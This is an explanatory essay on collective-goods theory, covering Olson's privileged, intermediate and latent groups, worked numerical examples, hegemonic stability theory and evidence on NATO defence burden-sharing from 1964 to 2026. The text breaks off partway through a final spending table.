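# Privileged groups and hegemonic leadership: when one dominant member supplies a collective good

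## What is a collective good, and why do groups undersupply it?

A collective good, also called a public good, benefits every member of a group once it exists, whether or not they contributed to it. National defence is the usual example, because an army that keeps invaders out of a country protects residents who evade their taxes as well as those who pay. Since members can benefit without contributing, groups tend to supply less of such goods than their members would like, and sometimes none.

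The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), gave a general account of why groups undersupply collective goods, but noted that one member with a large enough stake in a good may supply it alone. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger, in *The World in Depression* (1973), applied similar reasoning to the world economy and argued that it needs one dominant country to keep it stable. Scholars have argued ever since about how powerful states help and harm weaker ones.

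### Two properties

Economists usually define a public good as one that is non-excludable and non-rival (*Public Goods*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Non-excludable means that nobody can keep non-payers from using the good, and non-rival means that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A street light is a public good because the resident who pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it, and their use does not dim it. A bowl of rice is a private good, since its owner can lock it in a cupboard and whoever eats it leaves none for anyone else.

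Some goods have one property without the other. A cinema can usually admit one more viewer at no loss to the rest, but it can also turn away anyone without a ticket. Economists call such goods club goods. Fish in the open sea are the reverse, because nobody can keep boats from catching them, but every catch leaves fewer for the next boat.

Excludability matters most for the question of who pays. A good is excludable if its supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay, which lets the supplier charge for it or attach conditions to it. Olson defined collective goods by exclusion alone. He called a good collective if, once anyone in a group consumes it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the others in that group. The word "feasibly" allows for cases in which exclusion is physically possible but too expensive, so whether a good is collective can change with technology and law. For example,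 anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast for free, but digital broadcasters can shut out people who have not subscribed.

Olson also defined every collective good relative to a particular group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for people who must buy a seat in the stands. A collective good can also harm people outside the group. A tariff that benefits every firm in an industry raises prices for its customers, and military spending that protects one country can endanger another. Anyone who says a powerful state supplies a collective good therefore has to name the group that benefits.

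### Why the members hold back

Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even when every member is rational, wants the good and agrees on how to get it. Many earlier scholars had assumed that they would. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Public Goods* illustrates the difficulty with a small example.

Two neighbours, Bob and Sally, would each value a local radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. Together they value it at 200, which is more than it costs, so if they split the bill evenly, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. Neither gains by building it alone, because that means paying 150 for something worth 100. Each must decide whether to pay, with no binding agreement between them.

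| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob pays** | Bob 25, Sally 25 | Bob −50, Sally 100 |
| **Bob does not pay** | Bob 100, Sally −50 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

If Sally pays, Bob gets 25 by sharing the cost and 100 by leaving it all to Sally. If Sally does not pay, Bob loses 50 by building the station alone and loses nothing by staying out. Bob does better by not paying in either case, and so does Sally. As a result, nobody builds the station and both get nothing, though each could have gained 25 by sharing the cost. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

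Free riding means enjoying a collective good while leaving its cost to others. Strictly speaking, neither Bob nor Sally free rides, because there is no station to listen to. *The Free Rider Problem*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this outcome from a milder one, in which some members pay, the rest benefit without paying, and the group gets the good inefficiently. Complaints about burden-sharing in alliances usually concern the milder outcome.

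Adding members makes holding back more tempting. In a standard laboratory version, an experimenter gives ten people €10 each and lets each put any amount into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten. Each euro contributed becomes two, of which the giver gets back 20 cents and the other nine share €1.80. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with €20. Someone who keeps the whole €10 while the other nine give all of theirs leaves with €28. If all ten keep their money, each leaves with the original €10. Groups undersupply the good because a contribution is worth more to the group, here two euros, than to the person who makes it, here 20 cents.

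Olson argued that a member of a large organisation need not pay for fear that refusing would lead everyone else to refuse, because the loss of one subscription does not noticeably raise anyone else's burden. That fear is more reasonable in a small group. David Hume had made this point in 1739–40 with two neighbours who share a meadow and want to drain it. Each can see that the project will fail if he does not do his part, whereas a thousand owners would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

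Not every free rider problem is a prisoner's dilemma. A resident may be glad to let other taxpayers fund the police, yet find it worthwhile to join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police. For that resident, holding back is the better choice only as long as others contribute. This exception matters for a theory of leadership because a leader in Olson's sense is a member who would rather pay for the good than go without it.

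In laboratory experiments, people free ride less than the simple model predicts, but groups still end up well short of what they could have had. Players typically contribute between 40 and 60 per cent of what would be best for the group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of these experiments. Contributions fall as the game goes on, though never to zero, and they rise when players can talk face to face. Many people seem willing to give as long as others do, and cut back once they see that others do not.

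Students playing for ten euros are a doubtful guide to how governments behave, but Olson relied on evidence from whole states. He observed that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and provide the law and order on which all economic life depends. This is strong evidence about groups of millions, in which no ordinary taxpayer could pay for an army or would notice if a neighbour stopped paying for one. It applies much less directly to a group of a dozen governments, one of which may be richer than all the others together.

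### Four remedies

Compulsion is the oldest and most common remedy. Suppose a local authority fines any neighbour who does not pay for the radio station, and sets the fine at 80. If Sally pays, Bob now gets 25 by paying and only 20 by refusing. If Sally refuses, Bob loses 50 by paying and 80 by refusing. Paying is now the better choice in both cases, and since each neighbour ends up 25 ahead, both have reason to welcome the fine. People can thus vote for a tax that none of them would pay voluntarily. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why: when people vote on whether everyone must pay, they choose between having the good with everyone paying and not having it at all, so nobody can choose to ride free. Enforcement also costs money, since somebody has to pay for the inspectors and the courts. A government also has trouble finding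 out how much a good is worth to each citizen, because people who expect a bill in proportion to their answer have reason to understate it.

An organisation can also offer contributors a private reward that it can withhold from people who give nothing. Olson thought large voluntary associations survive mainly this way. Trade unions attracted members with cheap insurance as well as the prospect of higher wages, which non-members at the same workplace would often receive too. British lighthouses were funded in a similar way. A keeper could not bill a passing ship for the light, but the ship needed a berth, and the ports collected a lighthouse due from every vessel that called. A competitor may undermine this method by offering the reward without requiring the contribution, as American employers did when they began to insure their own staff, removing one reason to join a union.

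Members are more likely to contribute when they expect to deal with one another again, because someone who refuses today may find the others refusing tomorrow. Over time, a group can also develop a norm against free riding and shame those who break it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), documented communities that had kept shared natural resources from ruin without state regulation or private ownership. Such arrangements work best among people who can watch one another. They also depend on a threat that is awkward to carry out, because contributors who punish free riders by withholding their own contributions lose the good themselves.

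The remaining remedy is a member large enough to pay for the good alone. Suppose Sally values the radio station at 200 instead of 100 and nothing else changes. Bob still does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. Sally would prefer to share the cost, but she knows Bob will not pay, and building the station alone now leaves her 50 ahead. She builds it, and Bob listens for free. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". It needs only one member who gains much more from the good than the others do and can afford it, so it can get the good without a court, membership card or long memory.

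### Why states differ from citizens

Every modern state relies on compulsion to fund collective goods at home, but no world government can tax states or seize the revenues of one that declines to contribute. A majority of governments also cannot ordinarily force a government that votes against a shared expense to pay for it, as a majority can within a country. Powerful states do sometimes coerce weaker ones, but they are members of the group with interests of their own, and no authority stands above them.

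A stable system of exchange rates is an example of a collective good. It benefits every trading country, but each government can be tempted to devalue its currency, which makes its exports cheaper at its neighbours' expense. Eichengreen (1987) points out in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* that a stable system requires governments to give up policies like this and contribute voluntarily to stability. One would expect them to do too little of both. For Eichengreen, the puzzle is that stable monetary systems have existed at all, and that some lasted for decades.

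One proposed solution to the puzzle is a hegemon, a state whose economic and political power far exceeds that of every rival. Eichengreen defines a hegemon more narrowly, in purely economic terms, as a country whose market power, meaning a size sufficient to influence prices and quantities, is well above that of all others. The usual examples are Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the decades after 1945. Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that an open and stable world economy depends on one such state. Webb and Krasner (1989) explain in *Hegemonic stability theory* that Kindleberger's version rests on the logic of collective goods, in which small and medium-sized countries will be tempted to free-ride, so stability has to come from a country large enough to provide it by its own actions.

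So far the hegemon resembles Sally, who pays for the radio station while her neighbours listen, but in some versions of the theory it coerces the other states. Eichengreen distinguishes a "carrot" variant, in which the dominant country keeps smaller ones inside the system with something like side payments, from a "stick" variant, in which it threatens to retaliate against any country that breaks the rules. He also separates a benevolent strand of the theory, in which the dominant country's intervention benefits every participant, from a coercive one, in which it pushes the costs onto smaller states or keeps most of the benefit, perhaps all of it. Size alone doesn't show which description fits Britain or the United States, because a state rich enough to pay for the others is usually also strong enough to force them to contribute.

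To tell whether a dominant member pays for the others or takes from them in a particular case, one has to find out who bore the cost and who got the benefit. One also has to judge what the smaller members would have had without the dominant member, which is harder.

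## When will one member pay for a collective good alone?

Sally built the radio station because it was worth more to her than it cost. In the first chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson turned that reasoning into a general condition. Whether a member will pay alone depends on its share of the group's benefit and on the good's cost relative to its value to the whole group. Olson's algebra also gives the amount that member will buy, which is usually well below the best amount for the group.

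### Olson's condition

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara farm the same river plain and want an embankment to keep out floods. An embankment that protects one farm protects all three. Each benefits in proportion to the land they own, so Anna gets 60 per cent of the benefit, Ben 25 per cent and Clara 15 per cent. The builders start where the river floods most often, so each further metre adds less protection than the one before.

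In Olson's notation, T is the amount of the good, here the length of the embankment in metres, and C is the total cost of that amount. Vg is the benefit to the whole group, Vi is the benefit to one member, and Fi is that member's share of the group's benefit, or Vi/Vg. Suppose that, in thousands of euros, Vg is 20√T and C is T + 10. Each metre costs €1,000, and surveys and machinery cost €10,000 before anyone can start digging. Olson expected nearly all collective goods to have some start-up cost, either for technical reasons or because the group must first set up an organisation.

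A landowner who thinks of paying alone has to decide how much to build and whether to build at all. Another metre adds dVg/dT to the group's benefit, and the landowner gets only the fraction Fi of that. It also adds dC/dT to the cost, and the landowner pays all of it. It is therefore worth adding metres until

Fi × dVg/dT = dC/dT.

On the river plain, another metre adds 10/√T to the group's benefit and 1 to the cost. For Anna the equation is 0.6 × 10/√T = 1, so √T = 6 and T = 36. If she builds anything, she builds 36 metres.

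She will build only if her total benefit exceeds the total cost, start-up cost included. That requires Vi > C, and dividing both sides by Vg gives Olson's condition:

Fi > C/Vg.

A 36-metre embankment is worth 120 to the group and costs 46, so the cost is 38 per cent of the group's benefit (C/Vg). Anna's share of that benefit is 60 per cent, which is more than the cost, so she builds it. Ben and Clara would each lose money by building alone, whatever length they chose.

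| If each built alone | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benefit (Fi) | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Best length (T) | 36 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| Own benefit (Vi) | 72 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| Total cost (C) | 46 | 16.25 | 12.25 |
| Cost as share of group benefit (C/Vg) | 38% | 32.5% | 41% |
| Net gain | 26 | −3.75 | −7.75 |

With these costs, any landowner with more than about 32 per cent of the plain would build alone. But even a large share may not be enough if the start-up cost is high. If it were 40 instead of 10, Anna would lose 4 by building her 36 metres, and the plain would go unprotected even though a 100-metre embankment would make the three landowners 60 better off in total.

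Olson found the same logic in markets. Firms in an industry share an interest in a high price, but a firm that holds back output to raise the price bears all of the lost sales while its rivals collect most of the gain. Suppose a 1 per cent cut in the industry's output raises the price by 4 per cent. Leaving production costs aside, a firm with a quarter of the industry's sales then has reason to stop expanding, but a firm with a tenth does not. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, none would hold back unless a 1 per cent cut raised the price by 1,000 per cent.

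### Too little of the good, and a lopsided bill

Anna stops at 36 metres because the next metre would be worth 1 to her, which is what it costs. It would also be worth about 0.42 to Ben and 0.25 to Clara, so the group would get 1.67 for an outlay of 1. But neither Ben nor Clara will pay 1 for a metre that is worth less than that to them. The best length for the group is 100 metres, where another metre would add 1 to their combined benefit.

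Anna builds only 36 metres of the best length of 100, but the group still gets about four-fifths of the possible monetary gain because the early metres protect the most land. The three landowners are 74 better off in total at 36 metres, and would be 90 better off at 100 metres. Where the benefits of extra provision fall more slowly, a group that relies on one provider misses more of the possible gain.

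The gains are also oddly distributed. Anna pays the whole cost of 46 and is still 26 better off than she would be with no embankment. Ben and Clara pay nothing and gain 30 and 18. Ben gains more than Anna, although the embankment is worth less than half as much to him. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones and meant only that one member's sacrifice is out of proportion to its benefit. He thought the pattern might explain why large countries seem to pay more than their share towards bodies such as the United Nations and NATO. He later tested this idea on NATO with the economist Richard Zeckhauser.

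Inequality makes the undersupply less severe. An owner with 80 per cent of the plain would build 64 metres, and one who owned all of it would build 100. Voluntary payments produce the best amount only if the members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share its benefit. If Anna paid 60 cents of every euro, Ben 25 and Clara 15, each would want 100 metres. Olson gave the example of tenant farms where the landlord takes part of the crop but the tenant buys all the fertiliser. The tenant buys too little, and would buy the right amount only if the landlord paid the same fraction of the fertiliser bill as he took of the harvest.

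Economists call an arrangement like this a Lindahl equilibrium, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. The smaller members may well refuse it, even though it looks fair. If the landowners split the full cost of 100 metres in proportion to their land, Anna would net 54, Ben 22.5 and Clara 13.5. The group gains overall, but Ben and Clara each do worse than they did when Anna paid for everything. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, showed more generally that poorer countries can lose from such a switch. The risk is greatest when incomes are very unequal. When there are many countries, undersupply is usually so severe that even the poorer ones gain by paying their proportionate share.

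A less ambitious bargain would suit everyone. Going from 36 to 100 metres costs another 64. The extra length is worth 48 to Anna, so she would pay up to that much and needs at least 16 from Ben and Clara, who would together gain 32. Any contribution between 16 and 32 could benefit all three, but Anna has to get Ben and Clara to pay it.

### Why the large member's threat is weak

Anna could threaten to build less unless the others contribute. Olson thought others would seldom believe such a threat, because the large member loses more than the small one when the supply falls. He added that a small member has less to give, so the large member may gain too little from a successful bargain to justify the risk and trouble. The small member can gain a lot compared with what it risks.

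His first reason needs qualifying. Suppose Anna cuts the embankment from 36 metres to 25. She loses 12 in flood protection, more than Ben's 5 or Clara's 3. But she also saves 11 in building costs, so her net loss is only 1, which is less than Ben's. A small cut always does little net harm to a member who has chosen the amount that is best for it, because the last units were barely worth buying.

The threat is weak because Anna gains nothing by carrying it out once Ben has refused to pay, and Ben knows this. The cut would not lead Ben to build anything himself either. He would build only if Anna's embankment were shorter than 6.25 metres, and she would lose almost half her net gain by cutting it that far. If the same members deal with one another every year, Anna might accept a small loss now to make her next threat more believable. Olson said the bargaining problem was more complex than his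 brief treatment of it. He also considered only threats to withhold the good, but a powerful state can also threaten to close its markets.

Anna could also pay only the start-up cost and leave the building to her neighbours. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) distinguished these two strategies: a few committed members sometimes supply a good for others who do nothing, and sometimes pay the start-up costs to draw many others in. They found the first pattern most likely when each further contribution adds less than the one before, as it does on the river plain. If Anna paid only the start-up cost of 10, Ben would buy 6.25 metres and she would net 20. She nets 26 by building the embankment herself, so Ben has good reason to wait for her to do it.

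### When several members contribute

So far the example has assumed that each euro is worth the same to Anna, however many she has spent. Olson acknowledged in a footnote that this makes the result too stark, and credited Zeckhauser with pointing it out. After spending much of its income on the good, a member values its remaining money more highly and becomes reluctant to buy more. Members who have paid nothing are, in effect, richer, because they have the good and have kept their money. They will want more of the good and may start to contribute, unless it is something people want less of as they grow richer. These changes, which economists call income effects, tend to keep the largest member from paying for everything.

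Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) models a group in which each member divides its income between private consumption and a gift to the public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. They proved that, under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one outcome in which nobody wants to change their gift. They also showed that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total supply unchanged.

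In an example from Buchholz and colleagues, two countries each measure their welfare by multiplying their private consumption by the amount of the public good. Their combined income is 90, with 50 in the richer country and 40 in the poorer. Each does best by giving until its remaining private consumption equals the total amount of the good. The richer country therefore gives 20 and the poorer gives 10, which produces 30 units of the good and leaves each with 30 to spend on itself.

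After a transfer of 5 from the richer country to the poorer, both have 45. If the richer cuts its gift by 5 and the poorer raises its gift by 5, each still spends 30 on itself and enjoys 30 units of the good. Neither wants to change anything, so this is the new outcome. The transfer changes only how much each country gives, a result economists call neutrality. Peter Warr first proved it in 1983, according to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019), a review of the work that followed.

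The example also shows a milder form of exploitation. The richer country began with 56 per cent of the income and paid 67 per cent of the cost, and both countries ended up equally well off. Faias and colleagues explain that contributors with the same tastes always end up equally well off. Those with more income give more, until all contributors have the same amount left to spend on themselves. Only members whose income is too low to contribute end up worse off.

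Neutrality fails once a transfer changes who contributes. If the richer country has 70 and the poorer has 20, the poorer gives nothing and the richer supplies 35 units alone, more than the two supplied together when their incomes were closer. A dominant member can therefore raise the supply simply because it holds so much of the income. This may be usual in large groups. Faias and colleagues cite a 1988 result by the economist James Andreoni, who found that when many potential contributors have the same tastes, only the richest will give.

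The smaller members may then gain by giving money to the sole provider, a point Faias and colleagues credit to the economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. Suppose one country has 70, four others have 20 each, and all have the tastes described above. The rich country supplies 35 units. If each of the others gives it 1, its income rises to 74 and it supplies 37. Each poor country then has only 19 to spend, but its welfare rises from 700 to 703 because it enjoys more of the good. But each poor country would prefer that the other three make the payment, so the transfer is also a collective good.

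Neutrality implies that each unit of outside funding raised from the contributors displaces exactly one unit of voluntary giving. This result depends on assumptions that may not suit large states. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, a paper from the Canadian research centre CIRANO, showed that neutrality breaks down if contributors take into account how their gifts affect the relative prices of other goods. A country that dominates world trade, unlike a small donor, has good reason to consider these effects. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information about their own circumstances, a unit of outside funding can displace one unit of giving, less than one or more than one.

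### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson classified groups by whether anyone would pay alone and, if nobody would, by whether members notice one another's contributions. The three landowners are a privileged group, like Bob and Sally, because Anna would pay alone.

A group of equals can also be privileged. If three people each owned a third of the plain, any of them would make a net gain of 1.1 by building 11 metres alone, but each might wait for one of the others to do it. Olson therefore wrote only of a "presumption" that a privileged group will get the good, though he doubted that all its members would wait for ever. Anna's neighbours face no such uncertainty, because nobody on the plain except Anna would build.

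With four equal owners, nobody would build alone, because anyone who did would lose €3,750. If they shared the cost of 100 metres, each would pay €27,500 and come out €22,500 ahead. If one refused, the other three would each have to pay over €9,000 more. They would certainly notice and might drop the project, so the refuser has a reason to pay. Olson called this an intermediate group, one that may or may not get the good and cannot get it without at least tacit coordination. Coordination adds to the cost, since somebody has to contact the members, bargain with them and run any organisation they set up. A subset of the members may be enough to supply the good, an idea that later theorists developed as k-groups.

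If the same plain were divided among a thousand equal owners, each would pay €110 towards the 100 metres, and one owner's refusal would add about 11 cents to everyone else's bill. Nobody would react to so small an increase, so no owner has a reason to pay. Olson called such a group latent, because its members have the means to act but will not do so unless someone compels them or offers them a private reward.

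Whether members notice a refusal to contribute depends partly on what they know. Olson observed that an organisation can reveal refusals that would otherwise go unnoticed by publishing each member's contribution. He knew of no group that had gone much further. Governments already publish a good deal about their budgets and armed forces, so a group of states is closer to the group of four owners than to the group of a thousand, even when it has dozens of members.

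### Do larger groups fail more often?

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." In a larger group, he argued, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, any small subset is less likely to gain enough to pay for the good, and organisation costs more. As evidence he cited the sociologist John James, who found in one sample that committees that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14.

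Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that this conclusion holds only for goods whose cost rises with the number of people who enjoy them. Suppose the members of a university department buy computer terminals that everyone may use, and half the members want to work at any one time. Ten members need five terminals, and a hundred members need fifty. A member who buys one terminal for $500 gets a tenth of its use in the small department and a hundredth in the large one. The purchase is worthwhile only if she values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or more than $50,000 in the large one, so Olson is right that a larger group makes such a good harder to supply.

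A bridge costs the same however many people cross it. Economists call this property jointness of supply. Olson mentioned it in a footnote, but Oliver and Marwell complained that he never worked out what it meant for his argument about group size.

The thousand owners in the latent group divided a fixed benefit among themselves, so each had a tiny share. Suppose instead that Anna, Ben and Clara keep their farms on the river plain, and a hundred smallholders settle on other land that the same embankment would protect. Each newcomer gets a benefit equal to the square root of T, and nobody else gets any less. Anna's share of the benefit falls from 60 to 10 per cent. But 36 metres of embankment are now worth 720 to the group, so C/Vg also falls, from 38 to about 6 per cent, and Olson's condition still holds. Anna still builds 36 metres, because neither her own benefit nor her costs have changed.

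Olson had seen this possibility but dismissed it as empirically trivial, because the amount supplied would be tiny compared with the amount the group ought to have. On the enlarged plain the best length is 3,600 metres, a hundred times what Anna builds, and the 103 landowners get less than a fifth of the gain they could have had. As Oliver and Marwell would expect, Anna still builds when members are added, but her embankment falls further short of what the group needs as the group grows, as Olson said it would.

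For goods with jointness of supply, Oliver and Marwell went further and argued that a larger group is more likely to provide the good. If one person in a hundred is willing and able to pay for it alone, the chance that a group contains such a person is about 10 per cent in a group of ten and about 60 per cent in a group of a hundred. A group of a thousand is virtually certain to contain one. A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In one example, computer users want a program that costs $125 and are willing to give $5 each on average. If they all give the same amount, it takes 25 contributors. If a few are much more generous than the rest, it takes 15 contributors in a group of 100 but only 7 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group contains more very generous people.

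They also cited studies of American riots and campus protests in the 1960s, which found that the best predictor of unrest was the size of the local Black population or of the student body. These studies counted events, so they cannot show that a typical member of a large group was more willing to act. James's committees are also doubtful evidence, because an organisation that wants action may deliberately appoint a small committee.

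Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, challenged Olson even on prizes that a group must divide among its members. In their model, groups compete for different prizes, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The outcome depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises for each person. Suppose that losing h hours of free time places a burden of h² on someone. If ten people supply 100 hours equally, each gives ten hours and their total burden is 1,000. If a hundred people supply the same 100 hours equally, each gives one hour and their total burden is 100.

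They proved that when costs rise at least this steeply, larger groups win more often, even if the prize is a sum of money that members must split. When costs rise less steeply, larger groups still win more often if enough of the prize is public, meaning each member enjoys that part in full however many others there are. Even when larger groups win more often, their members each end up with less if the prize is entirely private.

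Esteban and Ray thought their condition fits people who give time better than people who give money, which might explain why lobbies of the rich tend to be small and narrow. They assumed that all members of a group are identical and deliberately left out anyone who would pay for the good alone, so their result applies to groups without a dominant member.

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, studied groups that succeed only if a minimum number of members take part. Each member knows its own cost of taking part but not the others'. They found that an unorganised group's chance of success approaches certainty as the group grows, provided the required number grows more slowly than the group's size raised to the power of two-thirds. For example, if a group grows a thousandfold, the required number must grow less than a hundredfold. If the required number grows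 faster than the two-thirds power, the chance of success eventually drops to zero.

An organisation can help even if it cannot force or pay anyone. It asks who is willing to take part and then calls on exactly as many volunteers as the project needs, so each knows that the project will fail if they refuse. Groups of thousands can gain a good deal this way, but if the number of volunteers needed rises too fast as a group grows, its chance of success still shrinks towards zero.

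When a good has jointness of supply, a sole provider's decision depends on what the good is worth to that provider, not directly on the number of beneficiaries. If Anna sold half her land on the original plain, she would keep 30 per cent, too little to make building worthwhile. If thirty smallholders bought the land, nobody would build and the river would flood them all. If Ben bought it, he would own 55 per cent of the plain and build 30 metres at his own expense, and Anna would become one of the free riders.

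## Does the largest member pay more than its share?

If Olson was right, the richest country in an alliance should spend a larger share of its income on defence than its allies do. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tested this on NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries formed in 1949 to deter a Soviet attack. Most of the European members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, even though they were closer to the Soviet army and less able to defend themselves alone.

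The two economists began the work in 1965 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalled that their task was to find an argument that the allies should spend more. They concluded instead that the United States was getting about as much help as it should expect, a conclusion that disappointed their superiors.

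### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, each country has a reaction curve, which shows how much it will spend on defence for each amount its allies might spend. Olson and Zeckhauser treated free protection as extra income. A country normally spends part of any extra income on other things, so its own defence budget falls as its allies' budgets rise. Where two allies' curves cross, neither wants to change its budget. If one country wants far more defence than the other, the curves may never cross, and the country that wants more pays for everything.

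They illustrated this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. The inhabitants have the same tastes and income per head, but Big Atlantis has twice as many people. Suppose national income is 200 in Big Atlantis and 100 in Little Atlantis, and each wants defence worth a tenth of its income, counting free protection as income. Before they form an alliance, Big Atlantis spends 20 on defence and Little Atlantis spends 10.

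Once they are allies, Little Atlantis gets 20 of defence free. Its income is in effect 120, so it wants 12 of defence. It already has more than that, so it cuts its own defence budget to zero and still has twice the protection it had before. Big Atlantis gets nothing free and goes on spending 20. If both countries spent a larger share of any extra income on defence, Little Atlantis would go on paying something, but still less than half of what Big Atlantis pays.

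The exception is a country that would spend all of any extra income on defence. If Little Atlantis were such a country, 20 of free protection would raise the amount of defence it wants from 10 to 30, so it would keep spending its own 10. Olson and Zeckhauser thought countries come close to this in all-out war or when they feel exceptionally insecure. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation increasingly strengthened its side. Even in these cases, the alliance as a whole buys too little defence.

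Size matters in the model only because a larger country usually values defence more. If two allies have equal incomes, the one more worried about the enemy pays more than its share.

### The 1964 figures

Olson and Zeckhauser compared the defence budgets of 14 members, leaving out Iceland.

| Member | National product, 1964 ($ billion) | Defence budget (% of national product) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 |
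| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

They ranked the members by national product and by the share of it spent on defence, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. For 1960 it was 0.64. Wealth per head did not explain the pattern, since Denmark and Luxembourg were among the richest members by that measure and spent the least.

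Portugal fits worst. It had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest spending, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. Turkey was poor too, but it bordered the Soviet Union. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Portugal and to 0.85 without both countries.

Treating only these two as special cases would be too simple. If Portugal spent heavily for reasons of its own, the United States may have too, since it had military commitments in Asia as well as Europe. Without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36 and is no longer significant. The 1964 result therefore depends a good deal on the United States, and nobody can say how much of its budget was meant for NATO.

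The evidence on shared facilities is more persuasive. NATO members paid for common supply depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages, so each paid only a fraction of the cost of any addition. In the model, small members have no reason to hold back under such an arrangement, and they did not. Relative to national income, Norway's share of these costs was seven times that of the United States, and smaller members generally paid more. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that another reason may be that the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, many of which were small.

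### Defence is more than one good

Armed forces often serve national purposes as well as common ones. Portugal's army in Angola, for example, did little to protect Belgium. Olson and Zeckhauser accepted this point and saw that such national purposes reduce free riding. They drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may field larger forces than allies who agree, because each has private reasons to arm.

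Later economists made this the centre of a new model, the joint-product model, in which one defence budget produces several goods at once. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, distinguished three of them:

- Deterrence is a collective good for the whole alliance. A nuclear arsenal that deters an attack on fifteen allies can deter one on eighteen at no extra cost, provided the enemy believes that its owner would use it for any of them.
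- Protection in a conventional war is only partly collective. An army stationed on one border leaves others exposed, and its owner decides where it goes.
- Some benefits go only to the country that pays. Britain's forces in the Falkland Islands were of no use to Italy.

The larger the part of the benefit that a country can get only by paying for it, the less it gains by relying on its allies. When that part is large, small members should spend about as large a share of their income as big ones do.

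NATO's changes of strategy allowed economists to test this. Until 1966 the alliance relied on the threat of massive American nuclear retaliation, which is close to a pure collective good. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack with conventional forces first and escalate if necessary. A member that neglected its army now risked becoming the weak point that drew an attack.

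The correlation between size and effort weakened at about the same time. According to Sandler and Murdoch, all the earlier studies had found it significant for 1950–66. It then mostly disappeared, except in 1973, and rose a little in the early 1980s without becoming significant again. In their own tests, they found no significant correlation in any year from 1988 to 1999.

They also compared each member's share of NATO's total spending with its estimated share of the benefit, which they calculated as the average of its shares of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders. In 1990 the Netherlands paid 1.47 per cent of the total and received 1.54 per cent of the benefit, while France paid 8.45 per cent and received 6.39. They found no systematic gap between the two shares across the alliance in the 1990s. This is weak evidence of a fair division, because weighting the three measures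 equally is a guess, as they admitted, and a test on 15 to 18 countries can easily miss a real difference.

Sandler and Murdoch expected the largest allies to bear a disproportionate share of the burden again, because peacekeeping also benefits countries that stay at home and only the largest allies were investing heavily in the means to send forces abroad. They also calculated that admitting Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to NATO would make the burden more uneven, though they thought all three were unlikely to join.

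### From 2 per cent to 5 per cent

The three Baltic states joined NATO in 2004 and are now its highest defence spenders relative to GDP. Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) gives the alliance's estimates for 2026: 5.33 per cent of GDP for Lithuania, 5.1 for Estonia and 4.92 for Latvia, followed by Poland at 4.68 and Greece at 3.65. The United States spends 3.17 per cent, Germany 2.69 and Belgium 2.

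The correlation that Olson and his co-author found has not reappeared. The same calculation on NATO's (2025) expenditure tables gives about 0.3 for 2014, which is not significant, and less than 0.1 for 2024. But a rank correlation gives Luxembourg as much weight as the United States. Comparing the United States with all its allies combined gives a different result.

| Defence spending (% of national product or GDP) | 1964 | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 |
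|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
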